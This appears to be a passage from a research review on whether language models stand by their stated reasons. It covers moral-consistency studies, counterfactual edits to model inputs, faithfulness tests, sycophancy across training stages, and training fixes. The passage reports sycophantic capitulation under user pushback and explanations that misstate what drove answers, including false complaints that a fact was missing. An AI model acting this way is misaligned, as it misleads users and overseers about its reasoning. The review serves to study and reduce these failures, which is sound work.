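Cross-examination also differs slightly from a new case, because it tests whether a model will acknowledge what its reason implies, not whether it will act accordingly. The recruiter could ask, "Does an applicant with one year of experience lack something the post requires?" The model might say yes and still shortlist Lind when it reads his CV. A thorough tester would use both tests. A model that passed the first and failed the second would be harder to excuse, because it would already have acknowledged the implication.

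### Moral principles and particular verdicts

Someone who says that lying is always wrong is committed to a view about every lie, including lies they have never considered. Shen, Clark and Mitra reported in 2025 that the moral positions models state can differ from their later decisions, as described in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026). Later studies have tried to locate the inconsistency more precisely, though not all of them start from a principle the model has stated.

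In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small open models four moral scenarios. In one, you tell your dying mother, who has dementia, that her late husband is at the grocery store. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts that appealed to duties, three to the greatest overall benefit and three to virtues, without naming any moral theory. AI agents and human annotators translated the replies into modal logic, which has symbols for what must, may or ought to be the case. The researchers then looked for conflicts between replies to prompts of the same type.

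They found conflicts in 9 of 36 pairs of replies to the prompts about duty. For the prompts about overall benefit, their table lists conflicts in 7 of 36 pairs, which is 19%, but gives the average as 22%. The abstract's headline figure of 78% comes from the dementia scenario with the prompts about duty, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted.

That scenario is a poor test of whether a model keeps to a theory. One prompt described the lie as a violation of the duty to tell the truth and asked whether lying was morally correct. Another asked the same about telling the truth, which it described as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. The prompts concern different actions and invoke competing duties. Llama 3.1 also never claimed to be guided by duty alone. It replied that the first answer depended on motives and consequences, and the second on weighing honesty against harm.

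Nokhiz and colleagues count these two replies as conflicting because their logical translations are not equivalent. But claims that are not equivalent can still be compatible, and most listeners would think a person who said both was repeating herself. In another of their examples, Llama called spreading a library budget across small branches "morally correct", and in its other reply said that favouring busy branches could be justifiable on utilitarian grounds. The translation turned "morally correct" into an obligation, which made the two replies contradictory. Much of the measured inconsistency may come from translations like these. A more direct test would have the model endorse a principle in its own voice and then give it a case that the principle clearly decides.

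Hosseini and colleagues come closer, because their models did state a judgement before facing a decision that might depend on it. They gave 12 models, some with and without extended reasoning, stories about two patients who need the same kidney. One patient has done nothing to harm their health, and the other has, for example, drunk heavily. The models rated the second patient's responsibility for the behaviour, for the disease and for missing out on the treatment. They also said who should get the kidney and whether it was fair to decide on the basis of behaviour. The models' earlier answers stayed in the context.

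On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated the patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, and people in an earlier study rated it at 4.42. Most of those people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models mostly chose at random. Extended reasoning tended to raise the models' responsibility ratings and, if anything, made the models more likely to choose at random.

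The models differ from people here, but their choices don't obviously conflict with their stated reasons. Believing that a patient is responsible for his drinking implies that he should not get the kidney only if responsible patients should go to the back of the queue. The models rejected that premise when they said that allocating by behaviour would be unfair. Many doctors hold a patient responsible for an injury and still treat them in turn. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the models have a stable moral outlook that differs from most people's.

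Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked whether models' choices fit any ranking. A ranking must be transitive, meaning that if disloyalty is worse than unfairness, and unfairness is worse than disrespect for authority, then disloyalty is worse than disrespect for authority. Anyone who makes the first two judgements and denies the third is inconsistent.

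The researchers chose seven kinds of wrong and showed five models, including GPT-5.2, every possible pair. They repeated this with six sets of examples, from severe to mild, and with the two situations in both orders. They recorded the probabilities that each model gave to "1" and "2" rather than sampling an answer. A set of choices fitted a ranking if, for every pair, the model gave at least a 50% probability to the wrong that the ranking placed higher. Of the 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a ranking at this threshold. Only 8 did at a 90% threshold, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets fitted the alternative explanation that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself.

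Sixty per cent is far above chance. Seven items make 21 pairs, so there are 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) possible patterns of choice, and only 7! = 5,040 of them fit a ranking without ties. A model that chose at random from each pair would produce such a pattern about once in 400 tries.

But reversing the order of the two situations changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok's ranking of physical harm moved from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least serious. A model that favours whichever situation comes first could produce a transitive ranking if the pairs always followed the order of the same list, and that ranking would reverse when the pairs were reversed. So transitive choices alone don't show that a model weighs one value against another.

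Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues combined all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that average ranking matched none of the individual sets. A developer could truthfully report that a model ranks physical harm above disloyalty on average, but a user who relied on the full ranking in a particular case would often be misled.

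These models had not stated a ranking that their choices could contradict. They also answered without reasoning first, so the study does not show whether reasoning would have made their choices more orderly. A ranking of principles also doesn't settle every comparison between examples. Someone who thinks physical harm is generally worse than disloyalty may still think that betraying a friend is worse than a light shove. In every set, people had rated the examples of physical harm as more severe than those of disloyalty, so even a stable ranking of these examples might have reflected their severity rather than a ranking of principles.

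### Exceptions

Ordinary generalisations allow for exceptions. A person who says eagles can fly because "birds fly" has not forgotten that penguins can't, and even "all birds can fly" may be a rule of thumb stated carelessly. Philosophers call a rule defeasible if further information can block its conclusion without refuting the rule itself. If the premise is read this way, it gives good reason to think that eagles can fly but no reason to think that penguins can.

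But if a model can add exceptions at any time, no premise constrains it. After seeing Lind's CV, it could add an exception to the two-year rule for his famous university, and then another for the next applicant's charming cover letter. Whether the model is applying a rule of thumb or breaking a commitment depends partly on what it says about the exception and partly on whether it treats later cases the same way, and precision measures neither.

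| Reply to "Can penguins fly?" | What happens to "all birds can fly" | Counts towards precision? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | The model keeps it and accepts a false consequence | Yes |
| "No." | It stands beside an incompatible claim | No |
| "No, so I was wrong to say that all birds can." | The model withdraws it | No |
| "No. I meant that most birds can, and penguins are an exception." | The model amends it | No |

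Only the false reply improves the score. The third reply is what an answerable model should write, and the fourth may be just as good, but both count as failures, as does the bare "no".

Hedges also make explanations hard to test. GPT-4 once explained an answer about whether a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 with the words "if all conditions align". When the follow-up changed one of the conditions, a volunteer in Hong and Roth's study could not predict the model's answer. The model can hardly contradict an explanation like this, because it implies so little about new cases. A test that rewards only precision, or how often the model's answers match what its explanation implies, therefore rewards vague explanations, so it also matters how much an explanation settles.

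To distinguish a rule that allows exceptions from a broken commitment, a tester could ask the model what exceptions, if any, its premise has before raising any awkward cases. The follow-ups would then include ordinary cases, exceptions the model listed, and cases that differ from the ordinary ones only in some tempting but irrelevant way. A model with a real rule of thumb should depart from the premise mainly on its listed exceptions. A model that departs just as often elsewhere is not following the rule it stated. The tester would have to repeat each case because the model's answers can vary between samples.

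When the model departed from the premise, the tester would show it both answers and ask which it stands by. If the model amended the premise, the tester would try the new version on further cases. These cases can test the new version only if it makes predictions, as a two-year rule that also admits graduates of leading universities does. "All birds can fly except those that can't" predicts nothing, so no case could contradict it.

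None of the studies of new cases described here takes this last step. Chen and colleagues leave follow-up conversations to future work, and Cross-Examiner stops after comparing the answers. Hosseini and colleagues' question about fairness comes closest, because it let the models reject the premise that would have linked responsibility to treatment. Sokol and colleagues pressed models to be consistent, but used a bad inference. An experiment that took this step would use a sound inference from a premise the model could reasonably abandon, and would count a clear retraction as a success.

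## Does changing the cited fact change the answer?

When the screening model rejects Ms Okafor for having only one year of experience, the recruiter can test that reason by changing her CV to show three years, leaving everything else the same, and asking again. If the model now shortlists her, her experience probably mattered. A second rejection is harder to interpret, because the model may have had other reasons for rejecting her.

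The test works best when the model's stated reason is that something is missing, because the tester can add exactly that. It also needs a control in which the tester changes something the model didn't cite. Without one, a model that reacts to any change in a CV would seem to be responding to the reason it gave.

### Supplying the missing fact

In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) ran this test on questions about people and films. A model read a question and several candidate answers, each with a short profile. It chose one, then named a candidate it had ruled out and said what that candidate's profile lacked. Rastogi then added a sentence to one of the profiles and asked the question again in a fresh conversation, so the model never saw its earlier rejection. Asking again without an edit produced the original choice in all 1,264 cases, so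 sampling noise can't explain the changes that followed an edit.

Llama-3.1-8B was asked which film's director died later, *The Hole* (1960) or *Nootrukku Nooru*. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, a 1921 film, because the profile did not mention the director's death. The table shows what it chose after each of four edits.

| Added sentence | Added to *The Hole in the Wall*, which the model had rejected | Added to *The Subterraneans*, which it never mentioned |
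|---|---|---|
| The film was Rollin's last, "as the director died in 2010" | Switched to *The Hole in the Wall* | Kept *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| The film was the 39th season of a Chilean football league | Kept *Nootrukku Nooru* | Kept *Nootrukku Nooru* |

Only adding the missing fact to the rejected film's profile changed the model's choice, and the model cited the new sentence as its reason. But the new answer was worse, because the question wasn't about *The Hole in the Wall*, and the film's profile lists a different director, Maxwell Karger. Rastogi took the added sentence from another film's profile and swapped the subject. It didn't have to be true, because the model's only stated objection was that the profile lacked the fact. The model could have rejected the film because the question wasn't about it, in which case adding a date of death should not have changed its choice.

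### What moved the choices

The largest of Rastogi's three runs had three parts. Part A tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four-option questions. Part B tested three other models on four-option questions, and Part C tested the Part A models on six-option questions. The table gives an odds ratio for each comparison, with its p-value in brackets. Rastogi corrected the p-values for the twelve comparisons, because any of them might look significant by chance.

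| Comparison | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, both at the rejected option | 3.57 (0.021) | 1.67 (1.00) | 2.13 (0.149) |
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, both at an unmentioned option | 2.83 (0.243) | 3.25 (0.245) | 4.40 (0.017) |
| Missing fact at the rejected option against the same fact at an unmentioned one | 1.89 (0.243) | 0.83 (1.00) | 2.04 (0.035) |
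| Irrelevant sentence at the rejected option against the same sentence at an unmentioned one | 2.11 (0.349) | 1.22 (1.00) | 4.00 (0.0008) |

The first figure is the best evidence that stated reasons matter. In 25 cases, the model chose the rejected option after receiving the missing fact but not after the irrelevant sentence. The reverse happened in 7 cases, so the odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57. The result held when any one model was removed. However, the two sentences led to different outcomes in only 32 of about 380 cases, and the net gain of 18 cases is less than 5% of the total. The sentences also differed in fluency. In the third of cases where their fluency was closest, the odds ratio fell to 2.00, which was not significant even without the correction.

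The result did not replicate in Part B, which was smaller, and Rastogi could not tell whether the effect was absent or the sample was too small to show it. All three models in Part B were also from the Qwen family or built on it, so they were a narrow test of whether the effect generalises.

Rastogi designed the study to detect an effect at the unmentioned option in Part A. This comparison matters because a complaint about a missing fact implies a general standard. If a film is rejected because its profile omits the director's death, every other film with the same gap should be rejected too, and supplying the fact should help any of them. The odds ratio of 2.83 was in the expected direction but was not significant after the correction. The same comparison was significant after the correction in Part C, but only because of one model, Mistral-7B.

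The strongest effect came from where Rastogi put the added sentence, regardless of its content. In Part C, the model switched to an option much more often when an irrelevant sentence was added to the rejected option's profile than when it was added to the unmentioned one's. This may be because the rejected option was already the runner-up. Before any edit, the models gave it a probability of 14% on average, compared with 6% for the unmentioned option, so a smaller change could have put it ahead. Rastogi tried to check this using cases where the two options started closer together, but nearly all of those came from Llama. Whatever the cause, a tester who only supplied the missing fact and counted the switches would attribute to the stated reason some changes that any added sentence could have produced.

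Changes in the models' probabilities did not always match changes in their written answers. In the film example, the probability of *The Hole in the Wall* rose from 5.5% to 7.9% with the date of death and to 8.9% with the football sentence, although only the date changed the written answer. Across the study, the missing fact had more effect than the irrelevant sentence by both measures, but the two often gave different results for the effect of placement. Rastogi tested three explanations for this difference and found support for none.

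Rastogi, an independent researcher working alone, used one collection of questions and small open models that are now old. Rastogi checked the scoring unusually thoroughly. An early version of the program that read the models' answers mistook a rejected option for the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses that Rastogi could check. With that error, six comparisons would have passed the correction instead of four.

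The study also found that in about 32% of the rejections that named a specific gap, the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. A user can refute such a complaint by quoting the profile. Asking the models what was missing raised the share of cases in which they complained of a gap from 20.8% to 72.5%. But the same share of complaints were false when nobody asked, so the leading question does not explain the false complaints. The 32% is approximate because Rastogi counted with word-matching rules, one of which treated "son" as a sign of parentage even inside "person" and "Johnson".

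### What an unchanged answer means

If Okafor's CV now shows three years' experience and the model still rejects her, its original decision may have had a second reason, such as a missing qualification. People often stop explaining after giving one sufficient reason, and nobody considers them unreliable for it.

Even a model that followed its rules perfectly could keep most of its verdicts when the cited fact is changed. Suppose a job has five requirements, and the model rejects anyone who fails any of them but mentions only one failure. If a rejected applicant has a 20% chance of failing each of the other four, independently, then correcting the cited failure leaves the applicant meeting all five requirements only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the time. In the other 59% of cases, the model should still reject the applicant.

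When only one candidate can win, supplying a missing fact may make a rejected candidate equal to the winner but not better. Rastogi also never edited the profile of the correct answer, so the option that received the missing fact usually remained wrong, and a model was often right to keep its original choice.

What the model owes after the edit therefore depends on how it worded its reason.

| What the model wrote about Okafor | What follows once her CV shows three years |
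|---|---|
| "Her experience is weaker than the other applicants'." | Nothing definite, because the others may have five |
| "Her short experience counted against her." | The case against her is weaker, but the verdict may stand |
| "She lacks the two years' experience the post requires." | The model must drop this complaint, but it may have another |
| "I would have shortlisted her with two years' experience." | The model must shortlist her or take the statement back |

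An unchanged verdict breaks a commitment only if the model used the last wording. A test that counts changed verdicts is therefore fair only when the model presents its reason as decisive, for example by saying "that was the only thing against her" or "with two years she would have been in".

The complaint about *The Hole in the Wall* was of the third kind. It committed the model to stop rejecting the film for that reason once the gap was filled, but not to choose it. In 15.7% of Rastogi's cases, the wording was weaker still, because the model had only ranked the rejected option below its choice. In Part C, when these cases were excluded, the missing fact no longer had a significantly larger effect at the rejected option than at an unmentioned one.

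For reasons of the third kind, a better measure is whether the model still cites a fact as missing after the tester has supplied it. Llama correctly continued to cite the director's death as missing after Rastogi added the football sentence, but doing so after the sentence about Rollin would have been clearly wrong. Rastogi has released every response, so someone could count such errors.

A changed answer is not conclusive either. The added sentence may just have drawn the model's attention to the option, and Rastogi accepts that the study does not show whether the stated reason caused the original decision. Whether it did is a question about faithfulness, and a model can be answerable without being faithful.

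### Asking the model what would change its answer

Researchers can ask models for the strongest wording directly. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes an early version, in which models edited a paragraph to reverse its sentiment with as few changes as possible. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that judges a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 to be at high risk of heart disease. When asked what would have to be different, the model says it would have predicted low risk if his blood pressure were 110. Anyone can check this by changing the blood pressure to 110 and asking again.

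Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3, on predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four facts. They asked each model about every combination of facts, such as all 1,920 pairings of age and education in the income task. This showed exactly where each model's answer changed, so they could tell whether a proposed edit to the facts would change the answer and whether a smaller edit would have been enough.

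When the researchers asked for any change that would alter the verdict, 97% of the proposals on the income task succeeded, but most proposals went much further than necessary. When asked to get a house above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house allowed 46% of the time, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Proposing such a large change is safe because it commits the model to almost nothing. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% of the proposals on the income task succeeded. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest change only about 15% of the time.

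Poor arithmetic does not explain this, because o3 made no errors in 1,000 trials comparing the sizes of changes. Unstable verdicts do not explain it either, because when the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3, 91.4% of its failed proposals failed every time. In 30 of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, the researchers found no attempt to predict its own verdict. The model wrote as if someone else's system would decide. Instructing it to predict its own behaviour raised success on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

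These failures are clearer than anything in Rastogi's experiment because each model predicted that a specific edit would change its verdict, and the edit didn't. But the researchers demanded an exact answer, and "I'd guess about 125" would have been a weaker commitment.

Larger models are better at editing a text to change their own classification of it. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten open models on film reviews and short descriptions. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. But changing "dull" to "engaging" would change almost any reader's verdict on a review, so a model can succeed with little knowledge of what would change its own classification in particular. The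 edits mostly stayed close to the original text, but the researchers could not check whether smaller edits would have worked.

In another version, the models first listed the words responsible for their classification and then changed only those words. These edits usually matched human-marked evidence more closely. Kalyvas and colleagues describe this version as less faithful, but its success rate was higher than the plain prompt's in 11 of 20 settings and lower in 9, including all six with the three largest Qwen models.

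*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) reports that a model's answer to the edited question also depends strongly on whether its original answer and the request for an edit are still in the context. In one example, a model tried to rewrite an arithmetic problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the new problem was 22, and the model answered 26. Re-asking in a fresh conversation, as Mayne and colleagues did, is the right way to test whether the model predicted itself accurately. A recruiter who wants to hold the model to what it said would ask in the same conversation, where the model can see its earlier answer.

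### Changing something the model did not cite

A tester can also look for facts that change the answer but the model never mentions. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues inserted words into a question until the answer changed, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted words. They tested T5-base, a small model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

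In one example, the first sentence described a man in a black suit playing music, and the second mentioned "a tall person in a suit". The model judged that the second neither followed from nor contradicted the first, because not all men are tall. After the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model judged the sentences contradictory and gave the explanation "A man is not a tall person."

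Leaving out "blue" makes the explanation unfaithful, but an omission doesn't break a commitment. The explanation fails as a reason because, if a man is not a tall person, the original sentence about a tall person should also have been a contradiction.

Atanasova and colleagues looked for insertions that changed the model's answer but that its explanation didn't mention. In the worst set-up on each of three datasets, they found one for 37%, 52% and 59% of the questions. They warn against reading these as overall rates of unfaithfulness, because the test checks only whether explanations mention insertions that changed the answer, and the result depends on how well their editing program finds such insertions. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) later used the same test with 20 GPT-written insertions per question.

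Their companion test is closer to answerability because it uses what the explanation says. It turns the stated reason into a new question and checks whether the model gives the same answer. In one case, the model explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. But when given just "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it directly contradicted that reason, answering that the second followed from the first because it was a rephrasing. The test is hard to extend because the rules for building the new questions fit only particular datasets, as *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out.

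Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the search for causes of model behaviour on open-ended prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. They sampled 30 responses to each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 picked out unexpected behaviour. Claude then ran 10 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt, sampling new responses and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred. A separate judge checked whether the experiments supported the proposed cause.

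In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 responses was wrong. According to the investigator's report, Gemma described each step of the calculation correctly before giving the wrong range. The steps it stated therefore implied the right range, but the misleading parameter names led it to give a different one.

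In another case, the answer changed although the cited fact stayed the same. Qwen3-8B had to pick two programmes from a list of 14, and in its chain of thought, it favoured *Phineas and Ferb* because it "was a big hit". The model picked that programme in all 30 responses when it was first in the list, but in only 4 when it was last. The model had called the programme a good choice, not the only one, so it did not quite break a commitment. But anyone who took the programme's fame to be the deciding factor would have predicted the model's choices badly.

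To measure how useful explanations are, the researchers asked other models to predict whether an edit would change the target model's behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if its rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if the rate moved by at most 15. Some predictors saw only the original conversation, and others also saw the target model's explanation of its behaviour. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve the predictions of any of the five predictors, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8.

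Karvonen and colleagues then trained the two Qwen models to write explanations like the investigator's, naming causes and the edits that would reveal them. These explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. The stronger predictors already did well from the conversation alone, so they had less to gain. The trained models also often confidently named specific edits that would not have had the stated effect.

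The researchers suggest that their results are less favourable than those in the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues because that study used classification decisions about structured data. Their own cases were chosen for being strange, and many were mistakes. A model that doesn't recognise its error is unlikely to explain it well, whereas rejecting a job application is a more ordinary decision to explain. The researchers also kept only cases with a clear and repeatable cause, so the results may not apply to behaviour with several interacting causes.

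They point out that anyone who can query the model can change the cited fact and see whether the answer changes, instead of relying on an explanation. If, according to the screening model's explanation, two years' experience would have changed the verdict on Okafor, the recruiter can change that line of her CV and run the model thirty times to check.

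## What training does to answerability, and attempts to improve it

Developers build a chatbot in stages. Pre-training produces a base model, supervised fine-tuning trains it on example conversations, and preference training then pushes it towards the kinds of reply that people, or models used in their place, rated more highly. If one of these stages teaches models to give up sound reasons under pressure, developers could change it, but researchers disagree about which stage is responsible.

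### Where capitulation enters

Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, on the theory that people reward agreement and models learn to agree. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, describe mixed evidence for this. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor eliminated this agreement. A blogger who reran one of their tests on OpenAI's base models found almost no such agreement. Genadi and colleagues reported in 2026 that small base models abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged without an argument. But Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that sycophancy in one 7-billion-parameter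 model emerged during preference training.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 open models from five families, covering the training stages developers had released. In some tests, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before a multiple-choice question. In others, the model answered first and the user then objected.

They also distinguished between how firmly a model holds its answer and how far a claim moves the model. A model's lead is ln *p*(its own answer) − ln *p*(the suggested answer), and the push is how much the claim reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose one model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested answer 20%, a lead of about 1.1. Another gives them 95% and 1%, a lead of about 4.6. A push of 2 changes the first model's answer but not the second's, although the claim moved both equally.

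Training after the base stage multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, while accuracy on most of the tests rose by only a few points. A released model could therefore change fewer answers than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight, because the claim had a larger lead to overcome. The base models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Ten comparisons of this kind, repeated across families and datasets, came out the same way in the base and released models in 196 of 200 cases. Mentioning an option without endorsing it ("One of the listed options is B") moved the models at least half as far as a professor's endorsement did, so part of the effect was not deference.

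Conversations gave a different result. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their answers and gave up almost none of those they held most firmly. The later models gave up between 6% and 52% of their firmest correct answers. When the user instead named another option, the later models switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

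Yao and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is two behaviours: deference to a claim in the prompt, which comes from pre-training, and capitulation in conversation, which comes from later training. This explains much of the disagreement, but the behaviours do not divide so neatly between the two stages. Llama's base model also switched about half of its answers when the user named an alternative, however firmly it had held them. A base model that keeps its answer after "Are you sure?" may not be resisting a challenge, since it was never trained to treat the user's words as one. One base model stopped giving answers in the second turn. The main tests also used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered with a single letter and faced only one objection.

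Preference training did not always make models give in more often. In the Tülu-3 family, models gave in to bare doubt most often after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced this. In the OLMo-2 family, models gave in more often after every stage. One released model, Qwen2.5, gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers when the user named an alternative, fewer than its base model did. So later training need not make a model more compliant, though the study can't show which part of Qwen's training made the difference.

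Removing bad training examples may not fix sycophancy. Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 examples that an automatic method had linked to sycophancy. This had little effect, although the same approach reduced other unwanted behaviours. Six other training methods that contrast better and worse replies produced at least as much sycophancy as the original method.

### How an opinion reaches the answer

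*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of a model that carry a user's opinion. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer has components called attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to the position the model is working on. The researchers took factual questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after a user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)". They then reran each question with the opinion included, but replaced one head's output with the output it had produced without the opinion. If this moved the model back towards the right answer, the head had helped to cause the error.

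Some of these heads select an answer regardless of the reason for it. To identify them, the researchers swapped the letters attached to two options, which changes the correct letter without adding an opinion. Heads that mattered both for the swap and when there was an opinion were selecting answers, while heads that mattered only when there was an opinion were carrying it. In Llama-3.1-8B, information about the opinion appeared around layer 12, and the answer began to form at layer 17. Replacing the output of four opinion heads cut the share of wrong answers from 100% to 13.5%. In the Mistral and Gemma models, the effect was spread over more heads.

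Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user named a different answer after the model had already replied. Only four were the same when the user just wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Several of the heads specific to this bare doubt held information about the model's original answer, and the researchers infer that these heads suppress it. Their results support the idea of two behaviours, but suggest that the difference depends on whether the user names an answer. Yao and colleagues instead distinguish between prompts and conversations.

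Seven of Llama's ten main opinion heads were already among the top ten in its base model, but the ten strongest had more than twice the effect after later training. This is consistent with later training amplifying something that pre-training produced. The researchers did not repeat the comparison for bare doubt, the case Yao and colleagues tie most clearly to later training. They also tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on factual questions, and Gemma gave way to bare doubt too rarely for them to study it.

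Switching off the opinion heads reduced sycophancy with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. But every user opinion in the experiment was wrong. The heads seem to carry a pointer to whichever answer the user prefers, so switching them off would probably also make the model less likely to accept a correct suggestion.

### Training a model to ignore hints

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains an irrelevant cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions. In one, the developer asks the model a plain question and saves its answer, then adds a sentence such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" and trains the model to give the saved answer. The other trains the model's internal activity on the longer prompt to match its activity on the plain one.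 Both made Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash follow wrong suggestions less often, without making them less accurate on questions that contained no suggestion.

Consistency training uses the model's own answers, so nobody has to write new ones when the model improves. But when a saved answer is wrong, the training teaches the model to stick to the error. Africa and Mani reported in 2026 that consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

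Irpan and colleagues measured sycophancy only with wrong suggestions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four versions of the method and tested them with correct suggestions too. They took questions that the models got wrong on their own and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Training reduced the influence of both kinds of suggestion by about the same amount. The reductions differed by at most 7 percentage points, and when they differed, correct suggestions usually lost more influence. A model can satisfy the training perfectly by ignoring every suggestion, so it doesn't need to learn to check whether one is right. Using the correct answers to choose the training examples mostly just weakened the effect.

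Ignoring the suggestions may have been sensible. Only about a fifth of those in the training data were correct, roughly the rate of random guessing, and none came with an argument. The models also answered with a single letter, so they had no room to work through a suggestion before accepting or rejecting it. The result still shows that resistance to wrong suggestions is poor evidence of good judgement.

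The training was also much less effective when the suggestion came at the end of the prompt, after the answer options, than when it came before the question. With the suggestion at the end, two of the four versions removed less than a tenth of the errors that wrong suggestions caused, and another made Llama slightly worse. This matters for pushback, which always comes after the model's answer. Training with suggestions in several positions helped, but did not make the models better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

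Consistency training could help the screening model meet the duty to keep a premise. A remark that Ms Okafor seems pleasant would be less likely to change what the model thinks the post requires. But the training would not teach the model to explain why the remark is irrelevant, which it must do to meet the duty to defend a premise.

### Training a model to know when to change

Training a model only to hold firm can make it stubborn, because a model that never changes its mind gets full marks. A test that challenges only correct answers rewards stubbornness for the same reason. If half of the training examples instead pair a wrong answer with a good objection, the model must distinguish good objections from bad ones to do well.

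The measurements by Yao and colleagues show how training could also unintentionally make a model stubborn. Suppose a model's wrong answer has a lead of 1.5 over the correct one, and a correct objection reduces that lead by 2, so the model changes its answer. If training doubles the lead to 3, the same objection no longer changes the answer. The model will look more robust in any test that challenges only its correct answers.

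Some evidence suggests that it helps to train models both on cases where they should accept persuasion and on cases where they should resist it. Gupta and colleagues report that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) found that training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting good persuasion, but that preference training could teach it when to accept. Yang and Yeung (2026) found that preference training taught this on one benchmark where supervised training on the same target answers failed. Wang and colleagues (2026) used suggestions that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether or not the suggestion was right. Their models kept their performance when the suggestion was right. Preference training may therefore cause capitulation or reduce it, depending on which replies it rewards.

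*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, however, reports that making models less likely to give in without good reason often also reduced justified changes of mind, even when the training aimed to preserve them. The two behaviours relied on overlapping parts of the models. Adjusting the models' internal activity to separate them brought modest gains on one test, and these varied by model. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted a user's wrong answer with how often they made useful updates. The two rates rose and fell together across models and across simple remedies, such as an instruction not to be sycophantic. Many remedies may therefore only make a model less willing to change its answers, whether or not it has good reason to.

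These training methods mostly reward the final answer. To train a model to meet its duties to defend and withdraw, a developer would also have to reward it for identifying the bad step in an objection and for admitting which of its own premises was false.

### Training explanations that predict behaviour

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train a model by rewarding its chain of thought when another model, the simulator, can use it to predict how the first model would answer an altered question. In the main version, the original question contains a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the altered question leaves it out.

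1. Create pairs of questions, with and without the cue.
2. Have the model answer both, writing a chain of thought each time.
3. Show the simulator the question with the cue, the model's chain of thought and its answer, and ask it to predict the model's answer without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its chain of thought to state the cue's influence, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly.
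5. Train the model to make the successful chains of thought more likely and the failed ones less likely, then repeat from step 2.

Before training, gpt-oss-120b rarely reported that a cue had changed its answer. On one set of logic questions, the simulator detected 12% of the answers that a cue had changed. After training, it detected 87% and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the others. Hase and Potts also report a 35-point gain on a set of exam questions. This gain is in the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers the simulator detected and the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identified, though their abstract calls it accuracy.

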